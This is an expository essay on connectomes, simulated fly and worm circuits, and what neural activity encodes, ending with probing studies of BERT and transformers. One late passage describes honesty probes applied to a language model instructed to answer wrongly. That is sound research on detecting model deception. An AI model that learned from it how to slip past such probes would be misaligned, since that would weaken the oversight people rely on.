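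The one clear exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons formed a group in both the wiring and the response network. Only two synaptic connections link them to the rest of the nervous system. The most highly connected neurons, or hubs, also differed. Of the 16 hubs in the response network, only AVEL and AVER, a left-right pair involved in crawling backwards, were also hubs in the wiring.

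The connections can still explain the responses despite this mismatch. A connectome lists direct connections, while stimulating a neuron reveals its total effect along every path. Suppose that neuron A excites C with a strength of 0.5 and excites B with a strength of 1, and that B inhibits C with a strength of 0.5. If the effects add up, the two paths cancel, and stimulating A does nothing to C despite the synapse between them. Without that synapse, stimulating A would inhibit C through B.

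The same reasoning extends to a whole network of units whose effects add up. Let W be the table of connection strengths. If the connections are weak enough for activity to settle, the lasting effect of a steady push on each neuron is

(I − W)⁻¹ = I + W + W² + W³ + …

where I is the effect of the push on the neuron itself, W covers direct connections, W² covers paths of two steps, and so on. The table of total effects can look very different from W, even though W determines it completely. An algorithm that sorts neurons into groups may then divide the two tables quite differently.

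Other analyses of the wiring have revealed more about function. *Symmetry group factorization reveals the structure-function relation in the neural connectome* (2019) describes a search for neurons that could be swapped without changing the pattern of connections. In the circuits for crawling forwards and backwards, the resulting groups matched known functions better than those from a standard algorithm that looks for dense clusters. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites an experiment in which inhibiting several hubs in the wiring disrupted coordinated activity across the brain.

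### A model restricted to the real connections

Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton, which had produced the stimulation data, also tried a different way of predicting the responses. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Creamer and colleagues (2024) built a model in which one neuron could directly affect another only where the connectome has a synapse. These effects were linear, with some random noise. The researchers fitted the strengths of the effects to recordings from some worms and tested the model on others. Its predictions of how individual neurons respond to stimulation matched the measurements 92 percent as well as repeated measurements matched each other. The model also captured responses between neurons that share no synapse, by passing signals through the neurons in between.

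In a control, the model used a shuffled connectome with the same proportion of possible connections present, and it performed much worse. Fitting the connection strengths to recordings was therefore not enough by itself, and it mattered which neurons connect to which.

Accounts differ on what happened when the model could use connections outside the connectome. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that such a model performed poorly. The preprint claims only that the extra connections did not improve the model's predictions of the responses. That shows that a model can do well without them, but not that they make its predictions worse.

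The connectome predicted the responses badly in 2023 but well a year later, probably mainly because the connection strengths came from different sources. The first simulation took them from anatomy, whereas Creamer and colleagues learned them from activity. The earlier study also tried fitting the strengths, but to do so it treated the network as linear and steady, which may have reduced its accuracy.

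The later result doesn't rule out an important role for neuropeptides. A model limited to synapses can reproduce the effect of a neuropeptide signal between two cells by strengthening an indirect path between them. The worm has plenty of such paths, since any neuron can reach any other in at most four steps, as Randi and colleagues noted in a 2022 preprint. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who took part in neither study, told The Transmitter that the model's success doesn't show where the causal influence comes from. Creamer himself said that signalling outside synapses may be very important for individual connections, even if most signals travel through synapses. The 92 percent figure also needs some care, because it is relative to how repeatable the responses are, and they vary a good deal between worms.

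### What the second premise can claim

The worm studies support the premise only in the sense that connections alone do not determine activity. Even the successful model needed recordings to set its connection strengths. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025), which simulates the neurons that control the worm's crawling, likewise takes its wiring from the connectome and its physiology from recordings. With realistic input from more than a hundred other neurons, it switched between forward and backward crawling much as a real worm does. Without any input, the core neurons settled into a constant state, according to the published version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*. The same connections with the same strengths thus produced quite different activity depending on the input from the rest of the nervous system.

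Wiring does tell us a good deal about activity, since shuffling it made the predictions much worse. How much it rules out depends on what else we know. *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons* finds computations that some wirings rule out. But it also proves that, if we assume only a few basic properties of neurons, such as a short pause after each spike, every network without loops has an equivalent in which signals pass through at most two neurons in a row. Unless we know more about how the neurons respond, learning that a network is shallow does not rule out any computation that a deeper one could perform.

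An artificial network's weight file contains the information for predicting activity that a connectome lacks. To get that information for a brain, researchers would have to measure the physiology of its neurons and synapses and the neuromodulators present at the time, which nobody has yet done in full. Because the same connections can produce different activity, a map of a brain's connections is not enough to predict its activity. But this is no reason to think that the activity would be hard to interpret once recorded.

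## How well connections and a known task predict activity

Researchers who know what a circuit does can use that knowledge to make up for some of the missing physiology. They build a simulation with the connections from a connectome, leave the neurons' unmeasured properties adjustable, and train it to perform the circuit's task with the methods used for artificial networks. If only a few settings of those properties let the simulation perform the task, its neurons should behave much like the real ones after training. This approach has produced the best evidence so far that researchers can predict activity from wiring.

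### A simulation of fly motion vision

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) simulated the circuits that a fruit fly uses to detect visual motion. They assembled the wiring from partial reconstructions of the optic lobe, the brain region behind the eye. The lobe consists of repeating columns that correspond to the facets of the eye, so they assumed every column has the same wiring and copied it across a grid of 721. The resulting network had 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

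Each simulated neuron follows a simple equation:

τ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + V_rest + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ) + eᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the neuron's voltage and eᵢ is the input from light, which only the photoreceptors receive. The time constant τ sets how quickly the neuron responds, and V_rest is its voltage at rest. The function f returns the sending neuron's voltage if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each weight is the product of three numbers:

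wᵢⱼ = α · σ · N

The synapse count N comes from the connectome. The sign σ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, and comes mostly from data on gene activity in each cell type. The strength of a single synapse, α, is unknown.

To reduce the number of unknowns, the team gave all neurons of a type the same τ and V_rest, and all connections from one type to another the same α. That left 734 free parameters: 604 synapse strengths, 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages. (There are 65 time constants and resting voltages because the model treats two parts of one very large neuron as separate types.) A network of about this size would have some 2.2 billion free parameters if any neuron could connect to any other with any strength.

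To set these parameters, the team showed the network clips from the animated film *Sintel*, for which the true movement at every point is available. A small second network, the decoder, estimated the movement from the simulated neurons' activity, and backpropagation adjusted both networks to reduce the error. Detecting movement requires comparing the present with the past, and the decoder received only the activity at the current moment, so that comparison had to happen in the simulated neurons. The training used no recordings from flies.

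Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models, which ended up with different parameters, and focused on the ten that did the task best. They compared the simulated responses with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons in the optic lobe respond more strongly to increases in light, and others to decreases. Experiments had established which change drives the stronger response in 32 cell types, and the median prediction was correct for all 32. The best model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving light edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the main cells feeding them are not selective for direction.

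The simulation also reproduced how a T4 cell detects direction. The T4 cells that respond most strongly to upward movement receive fast excitation from the centre of their field of view and slower inhibition from above it. An edge moving up reaches the excitatory inputs first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, but because the inhibition is slower, it arrives at about the same time as the excitation and weakens the response. Recordings from real T4 cells show the same arrangement.

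The models also made mistakes, such as predicting that Tm4 cells respond to a small flash of light in the opposite way from real ones. They leave out electrical synapses and neuromodulators, so they can't explain how those affect vision.

### What the wiring and the task each contributed

To find out why the models succeeded, the team rebuilt them with some of the information withheld. Models with the full wiring but random values for the 734 parameters still predicted the preferences for light or dark accurately, but they did poorly at predicting which cells detect direction and which direction those cells prefer. Models that were trained on the task but given only which cell types connect had to learn the connections between individual neurons, along with their strengths and signs, and they predicted activity poorly.

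The perfect score on light and dark is therefore weaker evidence for the whole method than it sounds. Every version of the models that had the signs of the connections predicted this preference accurately, probably because an excitatory connection passes on the sending cell's preference and an inhibitory one reverses it. Responses to direction also depend on timing, which a connectome does not record, so it had to come from training. Predicting whether a cell is selective for direction required knowing which individual neurons connect, and predicting which direction it prefers also required the synapse counts.

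Lappalainen and colleagues suggest that the method works partly because most neurons connect to only a small share of the others. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained a copy of each network that had the same connections but had to learn their strengths, then compared the activity of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80 percent did, because the extra connections gave the copy more ways to do the same task. When the copy also received rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the network was. Synapse counts give some indication of connection strength, which probably helped in the fly.

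Wiring predicts some properties of a neuron much better than others. Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, measured the visual responses of 91 fly cell types and compared them with predictions from connectomes. The predictions were accurate for orientation tuning, a cell's preference for edges at a certain angle, but surprisingly poor for the size of the area of the visual field to which a cell responds. Strong inputs also had a disproportionately large effect on the receiving cell. A model that makes connection strength proportional to synapse count, as the motion model does between any two cell types, may therefore underestimate the effect of strong inputs.

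### Several solutions to the same task

The 50 motion models fell into three groups based on their predictions for the T4 cells that prefer upward movement in real flies. In the first group these cells preferred upward movement, in the second they preferred downward movement, and in the third they had no preference. The average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the group with the direction reversed did only 0.4 percent worse than the correct group.

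A network that always reports no movement scores 5.77 on the same scale, according to Liu, so even the better models were not very good at the task. A slightly better score is weak evidence that a model works as the fly does. A recording from one cell type would be much more useful. The models with reversed T4 cells also had the wrong light or dark preferences for Mi4 and Mi9, two types that inhibit T4. Keeping only the models with the correct T4 direction left models that also had the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

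Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a general theory of this problem. One simulated network, the teacher, represents a brain. Another, the student, has the same connections but not the teacher's values for single-neuron properties such as gain. The full paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that the connections are often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a particular task. But if the student also learns to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its activity can come to match that of the teacher's other neurons too.

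A very simple network can show why a few recordings help so much. Suppose that the connection from neuron j to neuron i has strength aᵢbⱼ, and that the connectome supplies every a and b. Neuron i has voltage hᵢ and sends out a signal gᵢhᵢ, where the gain gᵢ is unknown. Then

dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + aᵢ(b₁g₁h₁ + b₂g₂h₂ + … + bₙgₙhₙ)

The sum in brackets is the same for every neuron. The voltages can therefore keep a fixed pattern, hᵢ = aᵢk, while the overall size k grows or shrinks:

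dk/dt = (G − 1)k, where G = a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + … + aₙbₙgₙ

The unknown gains affect the voltages only through the single number G. Activity dies away if G is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, much as the gain determined the outcome for the two units that inhibit each other. But anyone who records one neuron's voltage can divide it by that neuron's a to find k, then multiply k by each of the other a's to find all the other voltages, however many neurons there are. This doesn't reveal the individual gains, because many sets of gains give the same G. Without the connectome, the a's would be unknown too, and one neuron's voltage would be of little use for predicting the rest.

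Most networks need more than one such pattern to describe their activity. The number of patterns needed is the dimensionality of the activity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the minimum number of recordings depends on this dimensionality rather than on the size of the network. When they withheld the connectome, the student could not infer the activity of the unrecorded neurons. The theory also helps explain why a task may not determine the activity. If the network's output depends on only some of the patterns, training on the task does little to constrain the others.

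A recording doesn't narrow all the unknowns equally. Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, give an example with one neuron and two inputs, where

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

Suppose the neuron's output is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1. The first output means that w₁ + w₂ = 1, but the second means only that w₁ − w₂ is zero or less. Together they require w₂ to be at least 0.5, so the second connection is excitatory. The first could be excitatory, inhibitory or absent. An output of 0 constrains the weights less than a positive output does, because any total of zero or less produces it.

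The students had to find values for properties of individual neurons, whereas the motion model shared 734 parameters among more than 45,000 neurons. This difference may explain why the motion model's results seem better than the theory would suggest. The theory may also understate the difficulty of predicting real activity, because a student and its teacher are the same kind of simulation, and real neurons may not follow the equations that researchers choose for them.

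### Comparing real wiring with null wirings

If a model with the real wiring does its task well, the wiring may not be the reason, because a carefully tuned scrambled network might do just as well. Researchers therefore compare the connectome with null wirings, which are shuffled or rewired versions that keep some of its properties, such as how many connections each neuron has.

The connectome's measured advantage over random wiring can depend on how researchers set up the two networks. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) compared the connectome with a random network in the fly motion model. The connectome seemed to have a clear advantage early in training when both networks started from parameters already trained on the connectome. The advantage disappeared when both started from the same random parameters and the random network kept the original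 numbers of connections. The test covered only the first 5 and 10 training steps, so it doesn't show whether the connectome would have an advantage after full training.

Liu examined the problem more broadly, using models of three fly circuits and three ways of comparing wirings. In what we can call shared tuning, researchers adjust the unmeasured physiology until the model with the real wiring works, then use the same values for the null wirings. Liu describes this as current practice. In separate tuning, researchers search for good values for each wiring separately, then compare the average scores of each wiring's five best settings. Data-limited tuning is the same, except that they search only among values that fit independent measurements.

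Shared tuning favours the real wiring even if that wiring has no advantage. Suppose that at each setting of the physiology, the real and null wirings each have an even chance of scoring 0.9 or 0.6, independently of each other. If researchers keep only the settings at which the real wiring scores 0.9, its average will be 0.9 and the null's will be 0.75. To measure this bias, Liu labelled one shuffled network "real" and compared it with others shuffled in the same way. In six such tests, the average advantage that shared tuning gave the labelled network ranged from 0.015 to 0.184.

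Liu also gave the motion model a wiring in which every connection pointed the opposite way across the grid of columns. This reversed wiring is known to be nearly as good as the original, because its error would be within about 0.07 of the original's if the decoder also reversed the network's answers. But with the original parameters and decoder, its error rose by 32 percent in the ten best models. A shuffle that destroyed the spatial arrangement of the connections raised the error by only 7 percent. All 50 models ranked the two wirings in this misleading order. In the five models that Liu retrained for 20,000 steps, the reversed wiring still did worse than the shuffled one. So a null wiring may perform poorly only because it needs different physiology or a different decoder.

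### Learning about smells in the mushroom body

Liu's second circuit was the mushroom body. In the model, 685 neurons carry information about smells to 5,177 Kenyon cells, which connect to 96 output neurons. Another 323 neurons release dopamine, 307 in response to reward and 16 in response to punishment. If dopamine reaches an area while a Kenyon cell is active, the cell's synapses there weaken, which changes how the output neurons respond to the smell later. The model learned 60 smells in sequence, each paired at random with reward or punishment, and Liu scored how accurately it remembered them at the end. Liu ran it at 200 settings of seven unmeasured parameters.

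The fly's reward and punishment neurons mostly send dopamine to different output neurons, and this feature of the wiring helped in all three of Liu's comparisons. The real wiring scored higher than a null wiring that mixed the two groups' targets, by 0.22 with shared tuning, 0.40 with separate tuning and 0.22 with data-limited tuning.

The result was less stable for the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons. Liu compared them with a null wiring, made by shuffling the identities of the Kenyon cells so that the three subtypes exchanged outputs. The real wiring scored 0.09 higher than the null wiring with shared or separate tuning, but 0.09 lower with data-limited tuning.

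The reversal depends on one parameter, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. The outputs of these cells are less useful than average for the model's task, so the real wiring does worse as their share rises. The shuffled network is unaffected because its subtypes no longer have distinct outputs. The α′β′ cells make up 17.7 percent of all Kenyon cells, and in earlier experiments they were the most excitable. Liu therefore reasoned that they should make up more than 17.7 percent of the active cells, and the data-limited search used only values in that range. Tuning the model until it learns well tends to select values below 17.7 percent.

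This restriction is only a lower limit. Published imaging data allow a more direct estimate. An average smell activates about 30 percent of the α′β′ cells, compared with 10 and 7 percent of the other two subtypes. Combined with the connectome's cell counts, these figures imply that α′β′ cells make up about 44 percent of all active cells. When Liu tested shares between 34 and 50 percent, the model with the real wiring learned adequately at only 1 of 120 settings, and its final accuracy was 0.51, about the same as guessing. The shuffled network learned adequately at 34 percent of the settings.

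Real flies learn about smells, so a model that can't learn under realistic conditions must be missing something or being tested on the wrong kind of learning. Liu suggests that it may lack a form of inhibition specific to each subtype. Until the model works under realistic conditions, we can learn little about the fly by comparing the real and shuffled wirings, and we can't conclude that flies would learn better with shuffled connections.

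In these models, most of the claims about wiring did not depend on knowing any one missing value precisely. Liu checked 52 combinations of a claim and a parameter to see whether measuring the parameter could reverse the result. Only measuring the α′β′ share could do so, and only for the claims about Kenyon-cell outputs.

### The head-direction ring

The fly's compass circuit is the clearest case of layout revealing function. Its main neurons, called EPG cells, correspond to positions around a circle. At any moment a group of neighbouring EPG cells is active, and the position of this "bump" of activity represents the fly's heading. EPG cells excite their neighbours through loops with other cells, while Δ7 cells inhibit the opposite side of the ring, which helps keep a single bump in place. When the fly turns, PEN cells move the bump around the ring. The bump persists in darkness, so the circuit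 can store the heading without visual input.

Researchers can recover this ring from the wiring without recording any activity. Liu gave each EPG cell an angle using only its connections with PEN cells, and the cells fell into a ring. Liu did not use inhibition through Δ7 cells to assign the angles, but it was strongest between cells on opposite sides of the ring, as this kind of compass needs. Yad and Nabila also inferred positions from wiring, in two flies with anatomical labels. Agreement with the labels was 0.99 to 1.00, compared with 0.24 to 0.55 for shuffled controls.

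Liu then tested whether the real wiring can store a heading better than null wirings. Liu ran the 155-neuron model at 400 settings of six unmeasured parameters. In the memory test, an input set the bump at one of 12 headings and then stopped, and the model scored 1 if the bump stayed exactly where it was. The turning test measured how closely the bump's movement followed a signal for turning speed. The scores in the table come from separate tuning.

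| Wiring | Settings that kept a bump | Memory score | Turning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 42% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| PEN connections shuffled | 10% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Δ7 outputs shuffled | 5% | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Rewired, keeping each neuron's number of connections | 0% | below 0.29 | below 0.02 |

The real wiring also performed better with shared tuning. Liu had no independent measurements to restrict the compass model's parameters, so data-limited tuning was not possible. The result has therefore held in two of the three comparisons, while the separation of reward and punishment dopamine has held in all three.

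Models with a little more tuning give similar results. *From Synapses to Dynamics* (2025) describes a method that estimates the missing parameters for each cell type instead of each neuron. The resulting model used the raw connectome, which is much less regular than a textbook ring. It kept a stable heading and updated it accurately at a range of turning speeds.

However, the real wiring has less of an advantage when more parameters can be tuned. In earlier work that Yad and Nabila describe, the real wiring held a heading better than 24 of 30 rewired networks that kept each neuron's number of connections, which is too few to rule out chance. When they trained a separate gain for every neuron, even thoroughly shuffled networks could hold a heading, though their activity followed a distorted loop instead of a round ring. Liu's rewired networks had no individual gains and never kept a bump.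 Enough adjustable parameters can make up for wiring that doesn't suit the task, so the importance of the real connections is clearest in models with few adjustable parameters.

The ring layout doesn't determine the exact activity either. Yad and Nabila trained models with the real wiring to hold a heading to within about 1.6 degrees. Making every weight 1 percent stronger or weaker raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. When they moved the trained parameters to another fly's connectome, the median error was 82 to 92 degrees, about the same as guessing. Real flies probably don't rely on such delicate tuning, and imaging shows that their compass drifts gradually in darkness. *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics* (Biswas and colleagues, 2024) presents three versions of the compass that all match the recorded activity of the EPG cells but differ in what the inhibitory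 cells do. As with the T4 cells, recordings from a few more neurons could show which version is right.

### Where the task comes from

In all these models, the researchers chose the task. Lappalainen and colleagues trained theirs on motion because many experiments had already linked the circuit to motion detection. The trained model predicted how individual cells contribute, including some that nobody had recorded. But it could not have revealed that the circuit detects motion, because the researchers assumed this when they chose the task. The fly's visual system also does more than detect motion.

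Changing the task can change which neurons appear to matter in the same wiring. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) searched a simulation built on fly wiring for small sets of neurons that could perform a given task on their own. When only the task changed, the best sets found had 155 and 149 neurons. Apart from the input and output neurons, which the search always kept, the two sets had only 3 of 11 neurons in common.

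Wiring can sometimes suggest the task as well. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used connections in the fly's optic lobe to predict which areas of the view six cell types respond to. The predicted areas suggested that the cells detect the local orientation of what the fly sees, and Seung proposed that they help it recognise shapes. Currier and Clandinin later found that orientation is one of the properties connectomes predict well. But this reasoning depends on knowing that the inputs come from the eye and which part of the view each column covers.

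Interpreting the compass also takes knowledge from outside the ring. The ring's connections show that the circuit can store a position on a circle and shift that position in either direction. A circuit like this could track anything that repeats in a cycle, such as the time of day. Researchers know it tracks heading because they have watched the bump move as the fly turns.

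## What it means for neural activity to encode something

The argument's third premise is that even a complete recording of a network's activity would not be enough to determine what the activity encodes. Whether this is true depends on what "encode" means, and researchers use the word to make at least three different claims.

The weakest claim is that activity correlates with some fact X, meaning the activity tends to differ when X differs. A stronger claim is that an observer can decode X, meaning the observer can usually work out X correctly from the activity on a single occasion. The strongest claim, which the working definition of encoding requires, is that the network uses the activity as information about X, so that what later neurons do depends on that activity. A full recording and a list of what the animal saw are enough to test the first two claims, but not the third.

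The standard measure of how much activity R tells an observer about X is mutual information:

I(X; R) = H(X) − H(X | R), where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X before anyone looks at the activity, and H(X | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, both measured in bits. If half the pictures in an experiment show faces, the uncertainty about whether the next one shows a face is 1 bit. A neuron that fires for every face and for nothing else carries the whole bit. One that fires for 51 percent of faces and 49 percent of other pictures carries about 0.0003 bits. Its activity correlates with faces, but anyone guessing from a single response would be right only 51 percent of the time.

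A neural response can carry a lot of information about one feature only because it responds to another that varies with it. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If all the red apples are ripe and all the green ones are not, a response to colour carries just as much information about ripeness as a response to ripeness would. Researchers can separate the two by including ripe green apples. But they can only rule out the alternatives they think of, and many features of a natural scene vary together.

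### One bit that no single neuron carries

Information can also be present in a form that a particular decoder cannot extract. Suppose that neurons A and B are each active half the time, independently of each other, and that a stimulus belongs to category 1 when exactly one of them is active, a relation called exclusive-or.

| A | B | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
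| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The category is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether A is active or silent, so A carries 0 bits about it, and the same is true of B. Together they determine the category, so the pair carries 1 bit. A researcher who recorded the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither was related to the category.

A single linear readout, which computes w₁A + w₂B + c and reports category 1 if the total is above zero, can't extract this bit either. To get the two middle rows right, it needs w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. To get the other two right, it needs c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. These two sums contradict each other, so a linear readout can get at most three of the four rows right. Adding a neuron h that is active only when both A and B are solves the problem, because A + B − 2h equals the category in every row.

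Whether an observer can decode the category therefore depends on the decoder, and whether the network can use it depends on the neurons after the pair. The example also supports the third premise more directly, because the four patterns can be divided into two groups in seven ways, such as by whether A is active, whether both neurons are active, or whether exactly one is. The pair's activity determines all seven equally well, so recording it gives no reason to single out one as what the pair encodes.

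A complete recording would also include the later neurons. If one of them fired exactly when A and B differed, it might get the category from A and B, or it might get the same information from elsewhere. To find out, a researcher would need to know the connections or intervene on A and B. A wiring map therefore helps with interpretation, because it shows which neurons could get information from the pair.

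### Cells that respond to one person

In the 1960s, the neuroscientists Jerome Lettvin and Jerzy Konorski each suggested that very few cells, perhaps even one, might represent a familiar thing. Lettvin called them "grandmother cells" and Konorski called them "gnostic" cells. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the idea was hard to test until surgeons began implanting fine electrodes in people with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures.

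In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) showed pictures to eight such patients while recording from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. They recorded 993 units, each a single neuron or a few that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average these units responded to only about 3 percent of the pictures. Fifty-one units responded to quite different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One unit fired about five spikes for each of seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and was nearly silent for most of the other 80 pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to her in costume as Catwoman and to her written name.

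An observer could decode from these units, with few errors, whether one of those actresses was on the screen. This doesn't show that one cell encodes one person, a conclusion Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly rejected. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. The patients saw only about 90 pictures in a session, a tiny sample of what they could recognise. The Aniston unit also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*.

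The ease of finding such cells is evidence against a one-cell code. If only one neuron in a hundred million responded to Aniston, a search through 1,000 neurons would find it about once in 100,000 attempts. The researchers found many such cells in 21 sessions, so each person or object probably activates a large number of cells, and each cell probably responds to several things. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports a more recent experiment in which 314 units each responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those units also responded to the written name. It notes that any of the unresponsive units might also have qualified if the right concept had been shown.

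*An extension of the localist representation theory* argues that the brain uses grandmother cells widely. It cites a neuron that responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to nothing else in the experiment. The neuron might still respond to things that weren't shown. The paper's other main example, a neuron that responded to Oprah Winfrey, also fired for Whoopi Goldberg, though less strongly. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* presents a more common view, that a concept corresponds to a group of cells. A picture or a name activates part of the group, which then activates the rest.

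The responses also don't show what the cells are for. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. So these cells probably aren't needed to see a face, even though an observer can easily tell whose face it is from their activity. They may matter more for memory. Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that a full memory combines these cells with others in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which represent sensory details.

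There is stronger evidence that the brain uses the activity of face cells, which respond to faces in general. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite experiments in which damaging, silencing or electrically stimulating areas involved in face recognition affected face perception. These experiments show that face cells contribute to seeing faces, but not which step of the process they carry out.

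### Population codes

In a population code, the joint activity of many neurons carries the information, and each neuron may respond to a wide range of stimuli. Suppose that two neurons respond to something moving in direction θ with firing rates, in spikes per second, of

r₁ = 10 + 10 cos θ

r₂ = 10 + 10 sin θ

If r₁ is 15, the direction could be 60 or −60 degrees. If r₂ is about 18.7, the direction must be 60 degrees. Neither neuron is selective for 60 degrees, and each fires for nearly every direction, but the pair identifies the direction exactly. Real neurons are noisy, so a brain would need more than two to be as precise.

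When many neurons encode a feature together, the most selective neurons need not be the most important. Hu and colleagues describe a study of the prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in planning and decisions, in which researchers could still decode a feature of the task after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it. Artificial networks also distribute information across many neurons, and they can represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition.

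### Decodable information that the network may not use

Neuroscientists often decode from functional MRI, which estimates activity from blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, used scans of 15 people looking at 92 objects. For each small neighbourhood of voxels, they trained a classifier to draw a boundary between the activity patterns for animate and inanimate objects. They reasoned that if the brain uses a similar boundary, people should be quicker to classify objects whose patterns lie far from it, because those are the clear cases. They tested this with reaction times from a separate group of people.

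Animacy was decodable at 11,745 voxels, but distance from the classifier's boundary predicted reaction times to animate objects at only 6,410. In a second set of scans, the numbers were 8,824 and 2,015. For inanimate objects, distance did not predict reaction times at any voxel in either set. An experimenter who relied on decoding alone would have greatly overestimated how much of the brain has animacy information in a form known to suit this task.

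The study can't show that the brain ignores the information elsewhere, because the brain might read it in a way that the classifier doesn't imitate, or use it for another task. Predicting reaction times doesn't prove that the brain uses the information either, as Grootswagers and colleagues acknowledge, because both the times and the activity might depend on something else, such as how colourful an object is. *Decoding the Brain*, a philosophical critique of these methods, treats a correlation with behaviour as relatively weak evidence that the brain uses what an observer can decode.

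In an artificial network, researchers can remove the information and test how the network behaves without it. They usually decode with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used probes to remove information from BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a probe to recognise a grammatical property, removed the direction in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no new linear probe could do appreciably better than always giving the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

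| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could detect all three properties, but removing them had very different effects. BERT depended heavily on part of speech, whereas removing information about where phrases start did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much removing a property affected BERT's performance.

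In these tests, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, slightly more than removing random directions did. BERT may therefore have used this information a little. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. Information encoded as an exclusive-or of features could survive, and later layers might use it.

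Newer experiments have the same basic result and similar complications. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close brackets in the right order, so that "([{" must continue with "}". The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, in which a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier positions. A probe could estimate how many brackets were open, but removing the directions it used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4. Further tests found that the decodable directions helped determine where attention goes, so the lack of an effect on accuracy when they were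 removed does not show that the networks ignored the number of open brackets.

Probes for honesty matter more in practice, because developers want to detect when a model is being deceptive. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They split the model's activations into thousands of features, then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly in both reversed 13 to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features important only to the probe and 1 percent for random ones. When they chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the rest,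 the gap between the first two groups was smaller, at 12 percent against 8.5 percent. The features important only to the probe therefore had some influence on the answers, though less than their rank would suggest.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at an object's position changed the model's count, even though probes could recover little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those positions, but replacing the activations no longer changed it. Even when a network uses what a probe finds, the probe may not show where. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, one variable was decodable over a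 wide range of early layers, but altering it had by far the most effect in a single layer.

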